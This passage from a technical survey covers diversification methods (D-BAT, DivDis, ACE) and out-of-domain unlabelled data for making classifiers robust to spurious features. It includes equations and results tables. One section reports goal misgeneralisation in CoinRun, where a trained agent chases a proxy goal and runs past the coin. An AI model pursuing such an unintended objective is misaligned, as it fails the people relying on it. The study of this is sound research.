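The left-hand side is the unknown target error of $h_1$, and the right-hand side needs no target labels. The maximum is reached by the model $h_2$ that differs most from $h_1$ while still fitting the source labels. With two classes, $h_2$ is right wherever it disagrees with $h_1$ and $h_1$ is wrong, so if $h_1$ has learned a spurious feature, $h_2$ may be the better model. This $h_2$ resembles the critic in Rosenfeld and Garg's bound, and *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* places the two methods in the same family. Unlike the critic, which is only used to test another model, $h_2$ is itself a candidate for use.

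To find $h_2$ by ordinary training, Pagliardini and colleagues replace the condition that it must fit the source labels with the usual source loss, and add a penalty for agreeing with $h_1$ on $m$ unlabelled inputs:

$$\min_{h_2}\;L_{\text{source}}(h_2)+\frac{\alpha}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m A(x_i),$$

$$A(x)=-\log\big[p_1(x)\,(1-p_2(x))+(1-p_1(x))\,p_2(x)\big].$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities that the two models assign to the first of two classes. The expression in square brackets is the probability that two labels differ when one is drawn independently from each model's prediction.

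If both models give the first class a probability of 0.9, the probability that they disagree is $0.9\times0.1+0.1\times0.9=0.18$ and the penalty is $-\log 0.18$, or about 1.71. If one gives it 0.9 and the other 0.1, the probability that they disagree is $0.9\times0.9+0.1\times0.1=0.82$ and the penalty is about 0.20. If $p_1=0.5$ for an image, the penalty is about 0.69 whatever $h_2$ predicts, so the image has no influence on $h_2$.

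Pagliardini and colleagues found that training both models at once was unstable. It tended to produce two fairly complicated models and lose the simple one that standard training finds, which is sometimes the right one.

D-BAT provably finds the second feature in a case like the circles and squares. Let colour $C$, shape $S$ and label $Y$ each be 0 or 1, where 1 means red, circle and label A, and 0 means blue, square and label B. In the source data, $C=S=Y$. The first model predicts from colour alone, so $p_1=C$. The unlabelled data contain equal numbers of red squares and blue circles, the two combinations missing from the source.

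- For a red square, $p_1=1$ and the penalty is $-\log(1-p_2)$, which is zero only if $p_2=0$.
- For a blue circle, $p_1=0$ and the penalty is $-\log p_2$, which is zero only if $p_2=1$.

The source labels require $p_2=1$ for red circles and $p_2=0$ for blue squares. Together these conditions give $p_2=S$, the shape rule, for all four kinds of image. The proof needs unlabelled images that separate colour from shape. The unlabelled set must also contain no images like the source ones, because on a red circle the source loss would favour label A and the penalty would favour B.

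Pagliardini and colleagues tested D-BAT on six image datasets. In the first three, a simple spurious feature predicted every source label. This feature was either the colour of a digit or a 0 or 1 placed next to a picture of clothing or a vehicle. Waterbirds shows water birds and land birds on backgrounds of water or land, and the background matches the bird in 95% of the source images. The table gives target accuracy when the unlabelled images came from the target domain.

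| | Standard training | D-BAT |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits (10 classes) | 12.3% | 90.2% |
| Digit next to a coat or dress | 52.9% | 94.8% |
| Digit next to a car or truck | 50.0% | 73.3% |
| Waterbirds | 86.0% | 88.7% |
| Household and office objects (65 classes) | 50.4% | 51.1% |
| Hospital slides | 80.3% | 93.1% |

These results depend on labels that a developer may not have. Pagliardini and colleagues used a labelled validation set to set $\alpha$ and to pick the better of the two models. For the first five datasets, this set came from the target domain or had the same random combinations of features. For the slides, it came from the fourth hospital. The best $\alpha$ ranged from 1 for some of the simple datasets to one millionth for the slides, the smallest value they tried there. They explain that a large network can easily learn an artificial way to disagree, and that a strong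 penalty does harm if the first model is already right on most of the unlabelled images.

### Independence instead of opposition

DivDis, short for Diversify and Disambiguate, is the method that Lee and colleagues developed at the same time. It trains one network with several *heads*, small classifiers that share the same features. The heads learn together, and the objective rewards them for making statistically independent predictions on the unlabelled data:

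$$\sum_i L_{\text{source}}(f_i)+\lambda_1\sum_{i\ne j} I(\hat y_i;\hat y_j)+\lambda_2\sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\hat y_i)\,\|\,p(y)\big).$$

The mutual information $I$ measures how much one head's prediction reveals about another's,

$$I(\hat y_i;\hat y_j)=\sum_{a,b}p(\hat y_i=a,\hat y_j=b)\,\log\frac{p(\hat y_i=a,\hat y_j=b)}{p(\hat y_i=a)\,p(\hat y_j=b)},$$

and is zero if the predictions are independent. The last term keeps each head's class frequencies close to an assumed distribution $p(y)$, usually that of the source labels, so that no head can put all unlabelled images into one class.

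Lee and colleagues chose independence because two models can disagree on every input and still use the same feature. If one model labels red figures A and blue figures B, a model that swaps the labels disagrees with it on every image but still relies on colour. Each model's prediction determines the other's, so their mutual information is as high as for two identical models.

The table compares the two criteria for a second model when the first model classifies by colour. Each model gives the label it predicts a probability of 0.9. The "mixed rule" classifies large figures by colour and small ones by shape, and half the figures of each kind are large.

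| Second model | D-BAT penalty, all four kinds of image | Mutual information, all four kinds | D-BAT penalty, only blue circles and red squares | Mutual information, only blue circles and red squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour rule | 1.71 | 0.22 | 1.71 | 0.22 |
| Shape rule | 0.96 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Mixed rule | 1.34 | 0.05 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Reversed colour rule | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

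The first three rules fit the source labels, while the reversed colour rule misclassifies every source image. If the unlabelled data contain all four kinds of image equally often, mutual information favours the shape rule. D-BAT's penalty favours the reversed colour rule, and the source loss outweighs this only if $\alpha$ is below about 2.9. If the unlabelled data contain only blue circles and red squares, D-BAT finds the shape rule, and DivDis favours the mixed rule.

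This explains a disagreement between the two groups. Lee and colleagues showed that DivDis finds the right rule for points in a plane, where the source data fill two of the four quadrants and the unlabelled points come from all four. Pagliardini and colleagues repeated the test with unlabelled points from only the two quadrants missing from the source. They found that mutual information led to the wrong, diagonal boundary, and concluded that it is theoretically the wrong measure of diversity.

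### The spurious ratio of the unlabelled data

Benoit and colleagues studied the same problem for different values of the spurious ratio, the share of the unlabelled data on which the spurious rule is right. They proved that D-BAT recovers the correct boundary when this ratio is 0, and that DivDis does so when it is 0.5. For the proof, they assumed that DivDis's models are trained one after the other, with the first fixed to the spurious rule.

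The result for DivDis follows from a short calculation. With two equally common classes, independence means that the second model agrees with the spurious rule on half of the unlabelled data. If the spurious ratio is $r$ and the second model fits the source labels, the two already agree on a share $r$, where the spurious rule is right. They must then also agree on a share $0.5-r$ of the data where it is wrong. The second model's error on the images that matter is therefore

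$$\frac{0.5-r}{1-r},$$

which is 50% for $r=0$, 33% for $r=0.25$ and zero for $r=0.5$.

D-BAT fails at a ratio of 0.5 because it also penalises agreement on images that the spurious rule classifies correctly. Benoit and colleagues' proof assumes that predictions are completely certain, so the penalty for a single agreement is infinite and no choice of $\alpha$ can help. The second model then learns the reverse of the spurious rule, even though this contradicts the source labels. Real predictions are less certain, so the conflict is milder.

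The pattern was similar for images of a digit next to a car or truck. D-BAT did best at a spurious ratio of 0 and DivDis at 0.5, and accuracy was up to 30 percentage points lower at other ratios. Both methods fell to chance as the ratio approached 1, because the spurious and correct rules agree on all the unlabelled images at a ratio of 1. Changing $\alpha$ or training more models did not make up for an unsuitable ratio. D-BAT may have done so well on the coloured digits partly because each of ten colours was equally likely in the unlabelled images, which gave a spurious ratio of only 0.1.

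Measuring the spurious ratio takes target labels. A developer may still be able to guess it from how the data arose, for instance if there is no reason why animals and backgrounds should go together in the target domain. *ACE*, the Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation, needs only a lower limit on how often the two rules disagree. This *mix rate* is one minus the spurious ratio if one of the rules is correct. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, describe the method. With two heads, 1,000 unlabelled images and a lower limit of 20%, it works like this:

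1. Both heads learn to predict the source labels.
2. For each unlabelled image, ACE computes the probability that the first head says A and the second says B, and the probability of the reverse.
3. It takes the 100 images with the highest probability of the first combination and the 100 with the highest probability of the second, and trains the heads to give those answers with more confidence.
4. It ignores the other 800 images, then repeats the selection as the heads change. The limit starts at zero and rises to 20% during training, because the heads' early disagreements mean little.

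If colour and shape disagree on half of the images, a colour head and a shape head can satisfy these requirements perfectly. If the two rules disagree on only 10%, ACE also forces the heads to differ on at least 100 images where both rules give the same answer. A limit that is too low admits other pairs of rules, such as the colour rule and the mixed rule from the table, which disagree on 25% of the images.

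Daniels and colleagues tested mix rates from 0.1 to 1 on six image and text datasets in which a spurious feature predicted every source label. With a limit of 0.5, ACE did best at mix rates of 0.5 and above, but badly at lower rates. With a limit of 0.1, it did best at a mix rate of 0.1, and its accuracy fell as the mix rate rose. DivDis peaked at a mix rate of 0.5 and D-BAT at 1, as expected from Benoit and colleagues' analysis. ACE therefore works with a wider range of unlabelled data, but someone still has to set the limit. These accuracies count both the correct and the spurious labels, and Daniels and colleagues used test labels to match the heads to the two sets of labels.

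### Diversity is not enough

Covering every rule that fits the source labels would take far too many models. There are $2^{1000}$ ways to label 1,000 unlabelled images with two classes. Benoit and colleagues prove that even a large set of very different models may contain no good one. For $n$ unlabelled inputs, there can be $2n-1$ models, any two of which agree on at most half of the inputs and each of which is correct on at most half.

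Take four images that all belong to class A. Seven models might label them

AABB, ABAB, ABBA, BBAA, BABA, BAAB and BBBB.

Any two of these agree on at most two images, and none is right on more than two. D-BAT and DivDis usually need only two models because networks learn some features much more easily than others, and the second model tends to use the next easiest feature. The methods work if that feature happens to be the right one.

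The choice of network and pretraining therefore matters a lot. Benoit and colleagues compared many combinations on the household and office objects and on a version of Waterbirds in which bird and background always matched in the source data. The second-best choice was 10 to 20 percentage points less accurate than the best. No network was best on both datasets, and ImageNet accuracy did not reliably predict which choices would do well.

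Training more models did not close the gap. On the modified Waterbirds, D-BAT with its second-best network was 57.1% accurate on the worst combination of bird and background, whether it trained two, three, four or five models. DivDis scored between 48.4% and 51.7% with its own second-best network. These figures are for the best model in each set, so poor model selection can't explain the lack of improvement. DivDis got worse with many more heads, such as 64.

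The best network also depends on the unlabelled data. In a task based on CIFAR-10, Benoit and colleagues constructed two spurious rules, one that a simple fully connected network learned first and one that a convolutional network (a ResNet-18) learned first. They then changed only the unlabelled images.

| D-BAT's accuracy | Fully connected network | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled images contradict the first network's spurious rule | 89.2% | 56.7% |
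| Unlabelled images contradict the ResNet's spurious rule | 55.4% | 77.0% |

D-BAT worked when the unlabelled images always contradicted the rule its first model had learned. When they contradicted the other rule instead, the first model's rule was right on half of them, and D-BAT works poorly in that case.

### Choosing among the models

After training produces a colour model and a shape model, a developer still has to choose between them. Benoit and colleagues assume oracle selection, so their results are upper limits on what a developer could achieve.

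Lee and colleagues suggest labelling the few target images on which the heads disagree most, as in active model selection. If the better head is right on 90% of these images, a single label identifies it with probability 0.9, and the majority of three labels with probability 0.97. Randomly chosen images are less informative, but developers can label them before training and use the same labels for any set of models.

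DivDis needed only one well-chosen label to choose between its models on the images of a digit next to a car or truck. On the modified Waterbirds, it used 16 labels and reached 82.4% accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background. Choosing between two independently trained models in the same way gave 36.0%, so training the models to disagree was essential. In the same setting, DivDis with four target labels beat two methods that trained on 128.

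Lee and colleagues also reached 90.4% on the hospital slides, using unlabelled slides from the fourth hospital. This was better than the self-training and alignment methods they compared against, but they did not include contrastive pretraining, which had reached 91.4% on the same task.

A person can sometimes choose between the heads without target labels. Grad-CAM highlights the parts of an image that most affect a prediction. On a source image of a digit next to a car, it highlighted the digit for one head and the car for the other, although both heads gave the same answer. Anyone who knows that the labels refer to vehicles can pick the second head. This wouldn't work for the circles and squares, where colour and shape are in the same part of the image.

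Including hyperparameters increases the number of candidates again. Sixty-four settings with two heads each give 128 models, and in some settings neither head may be good. Lee and colleagues found that settings with high source accuracy also had high target accuracy, so source validation could be used to choose the settings. But they showed this on datasets such as the original Waterbirds, where 5% of the source images don't follow the usual pairing of bird and background. Daniels and colleagues choose settings by ACE's own loss on held-out source and target inputs, which needs no target labels. They argue that the D-BAT and DivDis losses are unsuitable for this because, for most spurious ratios, the correct pair of rules does not have the lowest loss.

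Averaging the models' predictions avoids having to choose one model. If a colour model and a shape model are both certain, their average is certain where they agree and undecided where they don't. With all four kinds of image equally common and ties broken at random, the average is 75% accurate, halfway between the colour model's 50% and the shape model's 100%. It also shows which images are doubtful, so a hospital could send those to an expert. Pagliardini and colleagues trained sets of four models on five classes of CIFAR-10 and tested them on unfamiliar images from another dataset. Ordinary sets often gave confidences above 0.9, while most confidences from sets trained with D-BAT were below 0.7.

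*Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (Lee, Williams and colleagues, 2024) weights each head in proportion to $e^{-k}$, where $k$ is the number of errors it makes on a few labelled target examples. If there were two heads, one with no errors and one with three, their weights would be 0.95 and 0.05. The method doesn't train the heads to disagree, but relies on random differences between them. It improved models that predict which of two chatbot answers a person will prefer, when preferences vary between people. It was less effective under severe covariate shift, and it can't recover a rule that no combination of the heads expresses.

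A related problem arises when a model adapts during use by lowering the entropy of its predictions. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (Shamsi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) ran one such method five times on blurred photographs, changing only the random seed. The final entropy was always between 0.241 and 0.249, but accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%. The run with the lowest entropy was only 34.6% accurate, so choosing the run with the lowest entropy would have missed the most accurate one.

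Shamsi and colleagues therefore adapt several copies of the model at once, push the copies apart and average their predictions. This improved accuracy by 1 to 4 points, depending on the type of shift. When images arrived one at a time, the full method gained 2 to 3 points. Averaging several copies without pushing them apart gained 2.2 points for one of the two networks, so most of the benefit in that case probably came from averaging.

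### Goal misgeneralisation in CoinRun

Diversification can also be applied to rewards. In *reinforcement learning*, an agent learns which actions to take from a reward it receives when it succeeds. *Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when the agent still acts competently in a new environment but behaves as if it were maximising a reward other than the intended one. This is analogous to learning a spurious feature, since both rewards fit everything that happened in training.

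CoinRun is a video game in which an agent must avoid monsters and lava to reach a coin. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent on 100,000 levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then tested it on 50,000 levels where the coin was in random places. In training, "get the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" earned the same reward. In the test levels, the agent ran past the coin and kept jumping against the right-hand wall.

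They then used an early version of ACE to infer what the reward might be:

1. The agent explored 50 of the new levels, moving mainly to the right, and saved images from the first 50 time steps of each. It received no rewards there.
2. ACE compared these unlabelled images with rewarded and unrewarded images from training and produced two candidate reward functions. One corresponded to reaching the right-hand end, and the other to getting the coin.
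3. A person looked at a typical high-scoring image for each candidate and chose the coin.
4. The agent trained for another 100,000 time steps in the new kind of level, with the chosen function as its reward.

A "prudent" version skipped the third step and maximised the average of the two candidates. For comparison, a simple program chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right.

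| | Levels in which the agent got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random moves to the right | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| ACE, average of both rewards | 65.42% |
| ACE, reward chosen by a person | 71.70% |

The standard agent was only 3.6 points better than the simple program, which suggests that it picked up coins because they were in its way. The ACE agent with one human choice was 16.2 points better and turned back for coins it had passed. The human choice accounted for 6.3 of those points, which is the difference between the two ACE agents.

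The test shows that the idea can work for rewards, but it covers a single game with two easily distinguished goals. The algorithm was proprietary, so other researchers could not check how it arrived at exactly these two candidates. Armstrong and colleagues also gave the ACE agents extra training in the new kind of level, but did not give the standard agent the same practice with its old goal. They don't report how much the scores varied between training runs, or how often an agent trained on the true reward in these levels would get the coin. Even the best agent missed the coin in 28% of them.

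### Disagreement without separate unlabelled data

D-BAT and DivDis need a set of unlabelled inputs on which disagreement makes sense. For a broad collection such as ImageNet, it isn't obvious what these inputs should be. Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, use difficult *training* images instead. They apply D-BAT's penalty to every labelled image $n$ with the weight

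$$w_n=\frac{\ell_n}{\bar\ell^{\,2}},$$

where $\ell_n$ is the combined models' loss on the image and $\bar\ell$ is the average loss over the current batch. Late in training, an image with a loss of 2 in a batch with an average of 0.5 gets a weight of 8. Early on, when the average is 2, an image with a loss of 8 is just as difficult by comparison but gets a weight of only 2, because the models' errors are not yet a reliable sign of difficulty. To save computation, each step compares only two randomly chosen models, and only the last two layers of a pretrained network are trainable.

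The table gives accuracies on ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs, after averaging the models' predictions.

| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One model | 37.9% |
| 5 models, DivDis | 36.3% |
| 5 models, D-BAT's penalty | 37.8% |
| 5 models, disagreement on difficult training images | 43.0% |
| 50 models with varied hyperparameters | 42.5% |
| 50 models, disagreement on difficult training images | 50.6% |

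D-BAT and DivDis used unlabelled images from ImageNet-R, which contains drawings and other renditions of objects. D-BAT's five models still made nearly identical predictions. However, Rubinstein and colleagues trained them together on fixed features, rather than one after another as Pagliardini and colleagues recommend. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of what the original method could do at this scale.

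Difficult training images can expose a spurious feature only if the feature predicts the wrong label for some of them. A land bird on water is difficult for a model that relies on the background, so it is useful for models to disagree on that image. If every source image is a red circle or a blue square, none is difficult for a model that relies on colour, and the method cannot separate colour from shape.

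Another approach is to alter the training images. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) blurs each training image with probability 0.3. Several heads learn the correct labels of the sharp images and learn to disagree on the blurred ones. The purpose is to recognise unfamiliar satellite and aerial images, and how the heads disagree may not matter much for that. Finding a better classifier would require an alteration that separates the spurious feature from the correct one. Blurring would not separate colour from shape, for example, because a blurred red circle is still red and round.

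## Unlabelled data from other and unrelated domains

Developers preparing a model for a camera or hospital that isn't running yet can only use unlabelled inputs from elsewhere. These may be close to the target domain or far from it. For example, slides from another hospital show the same two classes under different conditions. Photographs of trucks have the right format for an animal classification task but belong to none of its classes, and pictures of cartoon characters have almost nothing in common with tissue slides.

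None of these data show how often each kind of input occurs in the target domain, so they cannot be used for importance weighting or label-shift correction. They can still influence which features a model relies on and how it responds to unfamiliar inputs. Even data from domains close to the target may not help. In the WILDS 2.0 experiments, no method that used unlabelled pictures from 3,215 other camera traps improved on standard training.

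### D-BAT with and without target data

D-BAT trains a second model to disagree with the first on unlabelled inputs. Pagliardini and colleagues tested it on five tasks, once with unlabelled target data and once with other data.

| Task | Other data | Standard training | D-BAT, target data | D-BAT, other data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits 0 to 9 | | 12.3% | 90.2% | |
| Coloured digits 0 to 4 | Digits 5 to 9 in random colours | 27.1% | | 90.1% |
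| Digit next to a coat or dress | Digit next to other clothing | 52.9% | 94.8% | 89.0% |
| Digit next to a car or truck | Digit next to other things, such as frogs and cats | 50.0% | 73.3% | 58.0% |
| Hospital slides | Slides from the fourth hospital | 80.3% | 93.1% | 88.8% |
| Household and office objects | Artistic pictures of the same kinds of object | 50.4% and 51.7% | 51.1% | 51.7% |

The results for coloured digits are almost the same, but they come from different tasks. Guessing is right 10% of the time with ten classes and 20% with five, so 90.1% with five classes is a slightly smaller achievement than 90.2% with ten. Target data were clearly better in the next three tasks. Other data gave 86% of the improvement from target data for clothing, 66% for the slides and 34% for vehicles. D-BAT gained almost nothing from either kind of data on the household and office objects, where standard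 training scored 50.4% in the comparison with target data and 51.7% in the one with other data.

As in the tests with target data, Pagliardini and colleagues chose between the two models using labelled validation data from a shifted domain, so a developer without such labels should expect smaller gains. For the slides, the labels came from the same hospital as the unlabelled "other" data.

### Recognising the dataset

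Unlabelled data from other domains can work because they too can break the link between two features. In the clothing task, the unlabelled images pair the same two digits with shirts or trousers. A second model that uses only the digit would agree with the first on all of these images, so the penalty pushes it to use the clothing instead. This works even though the images show neither coats nor dresses.

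However, the second model can disagree with the first in another way. Suppose the first model sorts circles and squares by colour, and the only unlabelled images are red and blue triangles. The table compares three possible second models that all fit the source labels. Each model gives its predicted label a probability of 0.9 unless it is undecided.

| Second model | Penalty on blue circles and red squares | Penalty on triangles | Target accuracy |
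|---|---|---|---|
| Colour rule | 1.71 | 1.71 | 50% |
| Shape rule, undecided about triangles | 0.20 | 0.69 | 100% |
| Colour rule, reversed for triangles | 1.71 | 0.20 | 50% |

If the unlabelled images are blue circles and red squares, the shape rule has the lowest penalty. If they are triangles, a model that recognises triangles and reverses its answer for them has the lowest penalty, but it is no better than the first model in the target domain. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that their method fails when telling the two datasets apart is easier than learning a different feature. The method can still succeed with triangles if the network learns the shape rule more easily than a colour rule with an exception.

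This may explain why other data helped so little in the vehicle task. A network can easily tell a frog from a car or truck, whereas a shirt looks much like a coat. Pagliardini and colleagues did not test this explanation. Slides from another hospital contain both tumour and normal tissue, so a model that has learned the right rule can disagree on them with one that has learned a wrong rule. But the slides may also have a recognisable tint, so a model could still use the shortcut.

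Pagliardini and colleagues also tried to do without extra data by searching near each training example for a small change that makes the two models disagree. This worked for points in a plane but does not work for images, because an invisible change is usually enough to make two deep networks disagree, whatever features they use.

### Uniform predictions on unrelated data

Another approach is to train a model to be undecided about unrelated inputs. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, did this by adding a penalty for any prediction that favours some classes over others. With $K$ classes and $m$ unrelated inputs, the objective is

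$$\min_\theta\;L_{\text{source}}(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m\Big(-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K\log p_k(x_i)\Big).$$

With ten classes, the penalty for an image is lowest when every class gets a probability of 10%, which gives $\log 10 \approx 2.30$. If one class gets 91% and the others get 1% each, the penalty is 4.15.

Outlier exposure is meant to detect strange inputs. A simple detector flags an input when the model's confidence is below a threshold. Hendrycks and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector flagged 95% of the strange images, then measured how many ordinary images it also flagged. The strange images in the test came from different datasets than the unrelated images used in training.

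| Source data | False alarms before | False alarms after |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 6.3% | 0.1% |
| Photographs in 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 34.9% | 9.5% |
| Photographs in 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 62.7% | 38.5% |
| 200-class version of ImageNet | 66.3% | 14.0% |
| Photographs of 365 kinds of place | 63.5% | 28.2% |

The unrelated training images did not have to resemble the unfamiliar images in the test. A house-number classifier that had also trained on natural photographs became better at detecting emojis. The variety of the unrelated images mattered more. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, training on images from ten other classes raised the area under the precision-recall curve for detection from 59% to 78.5%, and using 30 classes raised it to 85.1%, but further classes added almost nothing.

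Outlier exposure trains a model to recognise unrelated data, but the model can learn the wrong cue. When Hendrycks and colleagues made outliers by adding noise to source images, the classifier memorised the noise pattern and became no better at detecting new kinds of image. In their text experiments, detection improved when they edited the unrelated sentences to look more like the source text, which removed easy clues to where a sentence came from.

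### Removing misleading features

In *Removing Undesirable Feature Contributions Using Out-of-Distribution Data*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2021) use the same objective to improve accuracy, in a method they call out-of-distribution data augmented training (OAT). They assume that misleading features occur in many kinds of image, while the features that determine the class do not occur in unrelated images.

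The circles and squares show how this could work. Let $c$ be 1 for red and −1 for blue, and let $s$ be 1 for a circle, −1 for a square and 0 for a triangle. A simple model adds up the evidence from both features:

$$p(\text{A})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_c c+w_s s)}}.$$

In the source data, colour and shape always match, so the loss is $\log(1+e^{-(w_c+w_s)})$ and depends only on the sum of the two weights. A model with $w_c=4$ and $w_s=0$ therefore fits as well as one with $w_c=0$ and $w_s=4$. On triangles, the prediction depends only on $w_c$. The penalty is 2.02 for the model that uses colour and 0.69 for the model that uses shape, which is the lowest possible value. Training on both sets of images thus moves the weight from colour to shape, and the model then classifies every target image correctly.

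If the task had been to sort by colour, the same triangles would have removed the correct feature. The calculation also depends on the model simply adding up its evidence. A deep network can learn to recognise triangles, give both classes 50% on them, and still sort circles and squares by colour.

Lee, Park and colleagues prove a related result for a linear model with fixed features. In their experiments, they add several kinds of unrelated images to the training data of two photograph datasets.

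| Unrelated images | CIFAR-10, 2,500 labels | CIFAR-10, all labels | CIFAR-100, 2,500 labels | CIFAR-100, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.4% | 94.5% | 24.4% | 74.9% |
| House numbers | 68.6% | 94.5% | 24.8% | 75.7% |
| Characters from *The Simpsons* | 70.1% | 94.4% | 27.0% | 76.0% |
| Photographs of other classes | 72.5% | 95.2% | 26.1% | 76.3% |

Even unlabelled images of cartoon characters improved the classification of photographs, but the gain on CIFAR-10 almost disappeared when labels were plentiful. These gains were measured on new images from the source domain, so they show that OAT reduces overfitting but not that it helps under distribution shift. When the training labels were random, a standard network memorised all of them, while a network trained with OAT still failed to fit many of them, which is consistent with reduced overfitting.

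Lee, Park and colleagues say that it is difficult to know in advance whether a particular set of unrelated images will help. In a ten-class task with 100 labelled images, adding photographs of places raised accuracy from 37.9% to 41.8%, but adding pictures of objects without a background instead lowered it to 36.2%.

They did test one kind of changed input, images that an attacker has altered slightly to cause errors. Adding unrelated data made models that already trained on such images more robust. Under a strong combination of attacks, accuracy rose from 48.3% to 50.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 48.3% to 53.8% on ten classes of ImageNet, while accuracy on unaltered images fell by about one point. However, such an attack is very different from a move to a new hospital.

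Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Unlabeled Out-of-Domain Data*, gave pseudo-labels to data from other domains instead of training the model to make uniform predictions on them. They found that such data improve adversarial robustness if they are similar to the labelled data and reduce it if they are too different.

### Detection and accuracy

Better detection of inputs that have no correct label in the task doesn't imply better accuracy on the target under covariate shift, where inputs are unfamiliar but do have a correct label. For example, a model can detect that a photograph of a cat is neither a circle nor a square and still give a blue circle the wrong label.

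Training on unrelated data can raise or lower source accuracy. In Hendrycks and colleagues' experiments, outlier exposure changed the error on CIFAR-10 from 5.16% to 5.27% when they added it at the end of training, and to 4.26% when they used it from the start. In *On the Importance of Regularisation & Auxiliary Information in OOD Detection*, Mitros and Mac Namee (2021) trained a network to respond differently to source and unrelated images. The probability that it ranked an image of a house number as stranger than a CIFAR-10 image rose from 89.6% to 99.2%, but its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 95.1% to 90.8%.

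The loss of accuracy can be larger under covariate shift. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) reports that outlier exposure improved detection on most benchmarks but reduced accuracy on shifted inputs by more than 10%. This is probably because a shifted input, such as a slide from a new hospital, looks partly like the source data and partly like an outlier. If the network treats it as an outlier, it gives the classes nearly equal probabilities, and small irrelevant details can decide which is highest.

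*The Best of Both Worlds* (2024) proves that, for detectors that use the highest class probability, detecting outliers conflicts with classifying accurately under covariate shift. As training lowers the outlier penalty, a lower bound on the error under covariate shift rises. The actual error may still be well above the bound, so a model can sometimes improve at both.

Mitros and Mac Namee's results on artificially corrupted photographs are more favourable. With unrelated images, their measure of error fell from 161 to 120 for CIFAR-10 and from 717 to 338 for CIFAR-100. But averaging predictions while randomly switching off parts of a standard network gave 121 and 537 without unrelated images. So the unrelated images may have helped on CIFAR-100, but there is little sign that they were needed on CIFAR-10.

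A model should classify some shifted inputs and reject others. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) argues that some covariate shifts make the original task meaningless. If a slide is so blurred that nobody could see a tumour, a warning is more useful than a guess. A slide with an unusual stain can still be diagnosed, and a model that rejects it leaves more work for the pathologist. If a model that sorts by colour rejects all blue circles and red squares, it makes no errors on the remaining images, but an expert must classify half of the target data.

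### Pseudo-labels for images from other classes

In *semi-supervised learning*, a model trains on a few labelled inputs and many unlabelled ones, normally from the same distribution. The methods are largely the same as those for self-training on target data. *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* (Oliver et al., 2018) tested what happens when the unlabelled images show different classes from the labelled ones.

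Oliver and colleagues trained networks to recognise six kinds of animal in CIFAR-10, with 400 labelled images of each. The unlabelled images came from four classes, and the number of these that were among the six animals varied from none to all four. All the semi-supervised methods became less accurate when the classes did not match, and some did worse than a network trained without any unlabelled images. In a test with 4,000 labels and matching classes, the same family of methods had reduced the error from 20.3% to between 13.1% and 17.8%. The researchers did not retune the methods for the mismatched data, and doing so might have reduced the harm.

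The harm is not surprising if we compare the predictions that different objectives reward for a photograph of a truck:

| Objective | Prediction with the lowest penalty |
|---|---|
| Entropy minimisation or self-training | One of the six animals, with near certainty |
| Outlier exposure or OAT | A probability of one sixth for each animal |
| D-BAT | A different animal from the first model's prediction |

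No animal label is correct for a truck, so every pseudo-label given to a truck is wrong. If the network labels trucks "horse", it may learn to associate wheels and roads with horses.

Later methods try to limit this damage. In *RealMix*, Nair, Fuentes Alonso and Beltramelli (2019) report that, of the methods they tested, only theirs beat training without unlabelled data when the mismatch was large. *AuxMix* (2022) reports improvements even when the unlabelled images are photographs of birds or random noise. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2024) review this work in *Robust Semi-Supervised Learning in Open Environments* and argue that such methods are needed because checking unlabelled data by hand would defeat the purpose of using it.

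Pre-training on labelled data from other classes can work better than semi-supervised learning with unlabelled data from the target classes. Oliver and colleagues trained a network on ImageNet, excluding the 252 classes that resemble those in CIFAR-10, and then fine-tuned it on 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images. Its error was 12.9%, compared with 13.1% for the best semi-supervised method. The same approach did not give convincing results on images of house numbers, which look very different from the photographs in ImageNet.

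### Other-domain data and gaps between classes

If the unlabelled data show the right classes in a slightly different domain, they may indicate where one class ends and the next begins. Saberi, Movasaghinia and colleagues (2023), in *Out-Of-Domain Unlabeled Data Improves Generalization*, use them to keep the boundary between classes out of crowded regions. Their objective uses a robust loss, which is the worst loss at any nearby point $z$, minus a cost for the distance:

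$$\phi_\gamma(x,y)=\max_z\big[\ell(f(z),y)-\gamma\,\|z-x\|\big].$$

With $n$ labelled source inputs, $m$ unlabelled inputs $x'_j$ and the model's own predictions $\hat y'_j$ as pseudo-labels, they minimise

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\phi_\gamma(x_i,y_i)+\frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_{j=1}^m\phi_{\gamma'}(x'_j,\hat y'_j).$$

Suppose the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, and that $\gamma'=1$. An unlabelled input 0.4 from the boundary then adds a penalty of $1-0.4=0.6$, because a move of 0.4 would change its label. An input more than 1 away adds nothing. The total penalty is lowest when the boundary runs through a gap between groups of inputs.

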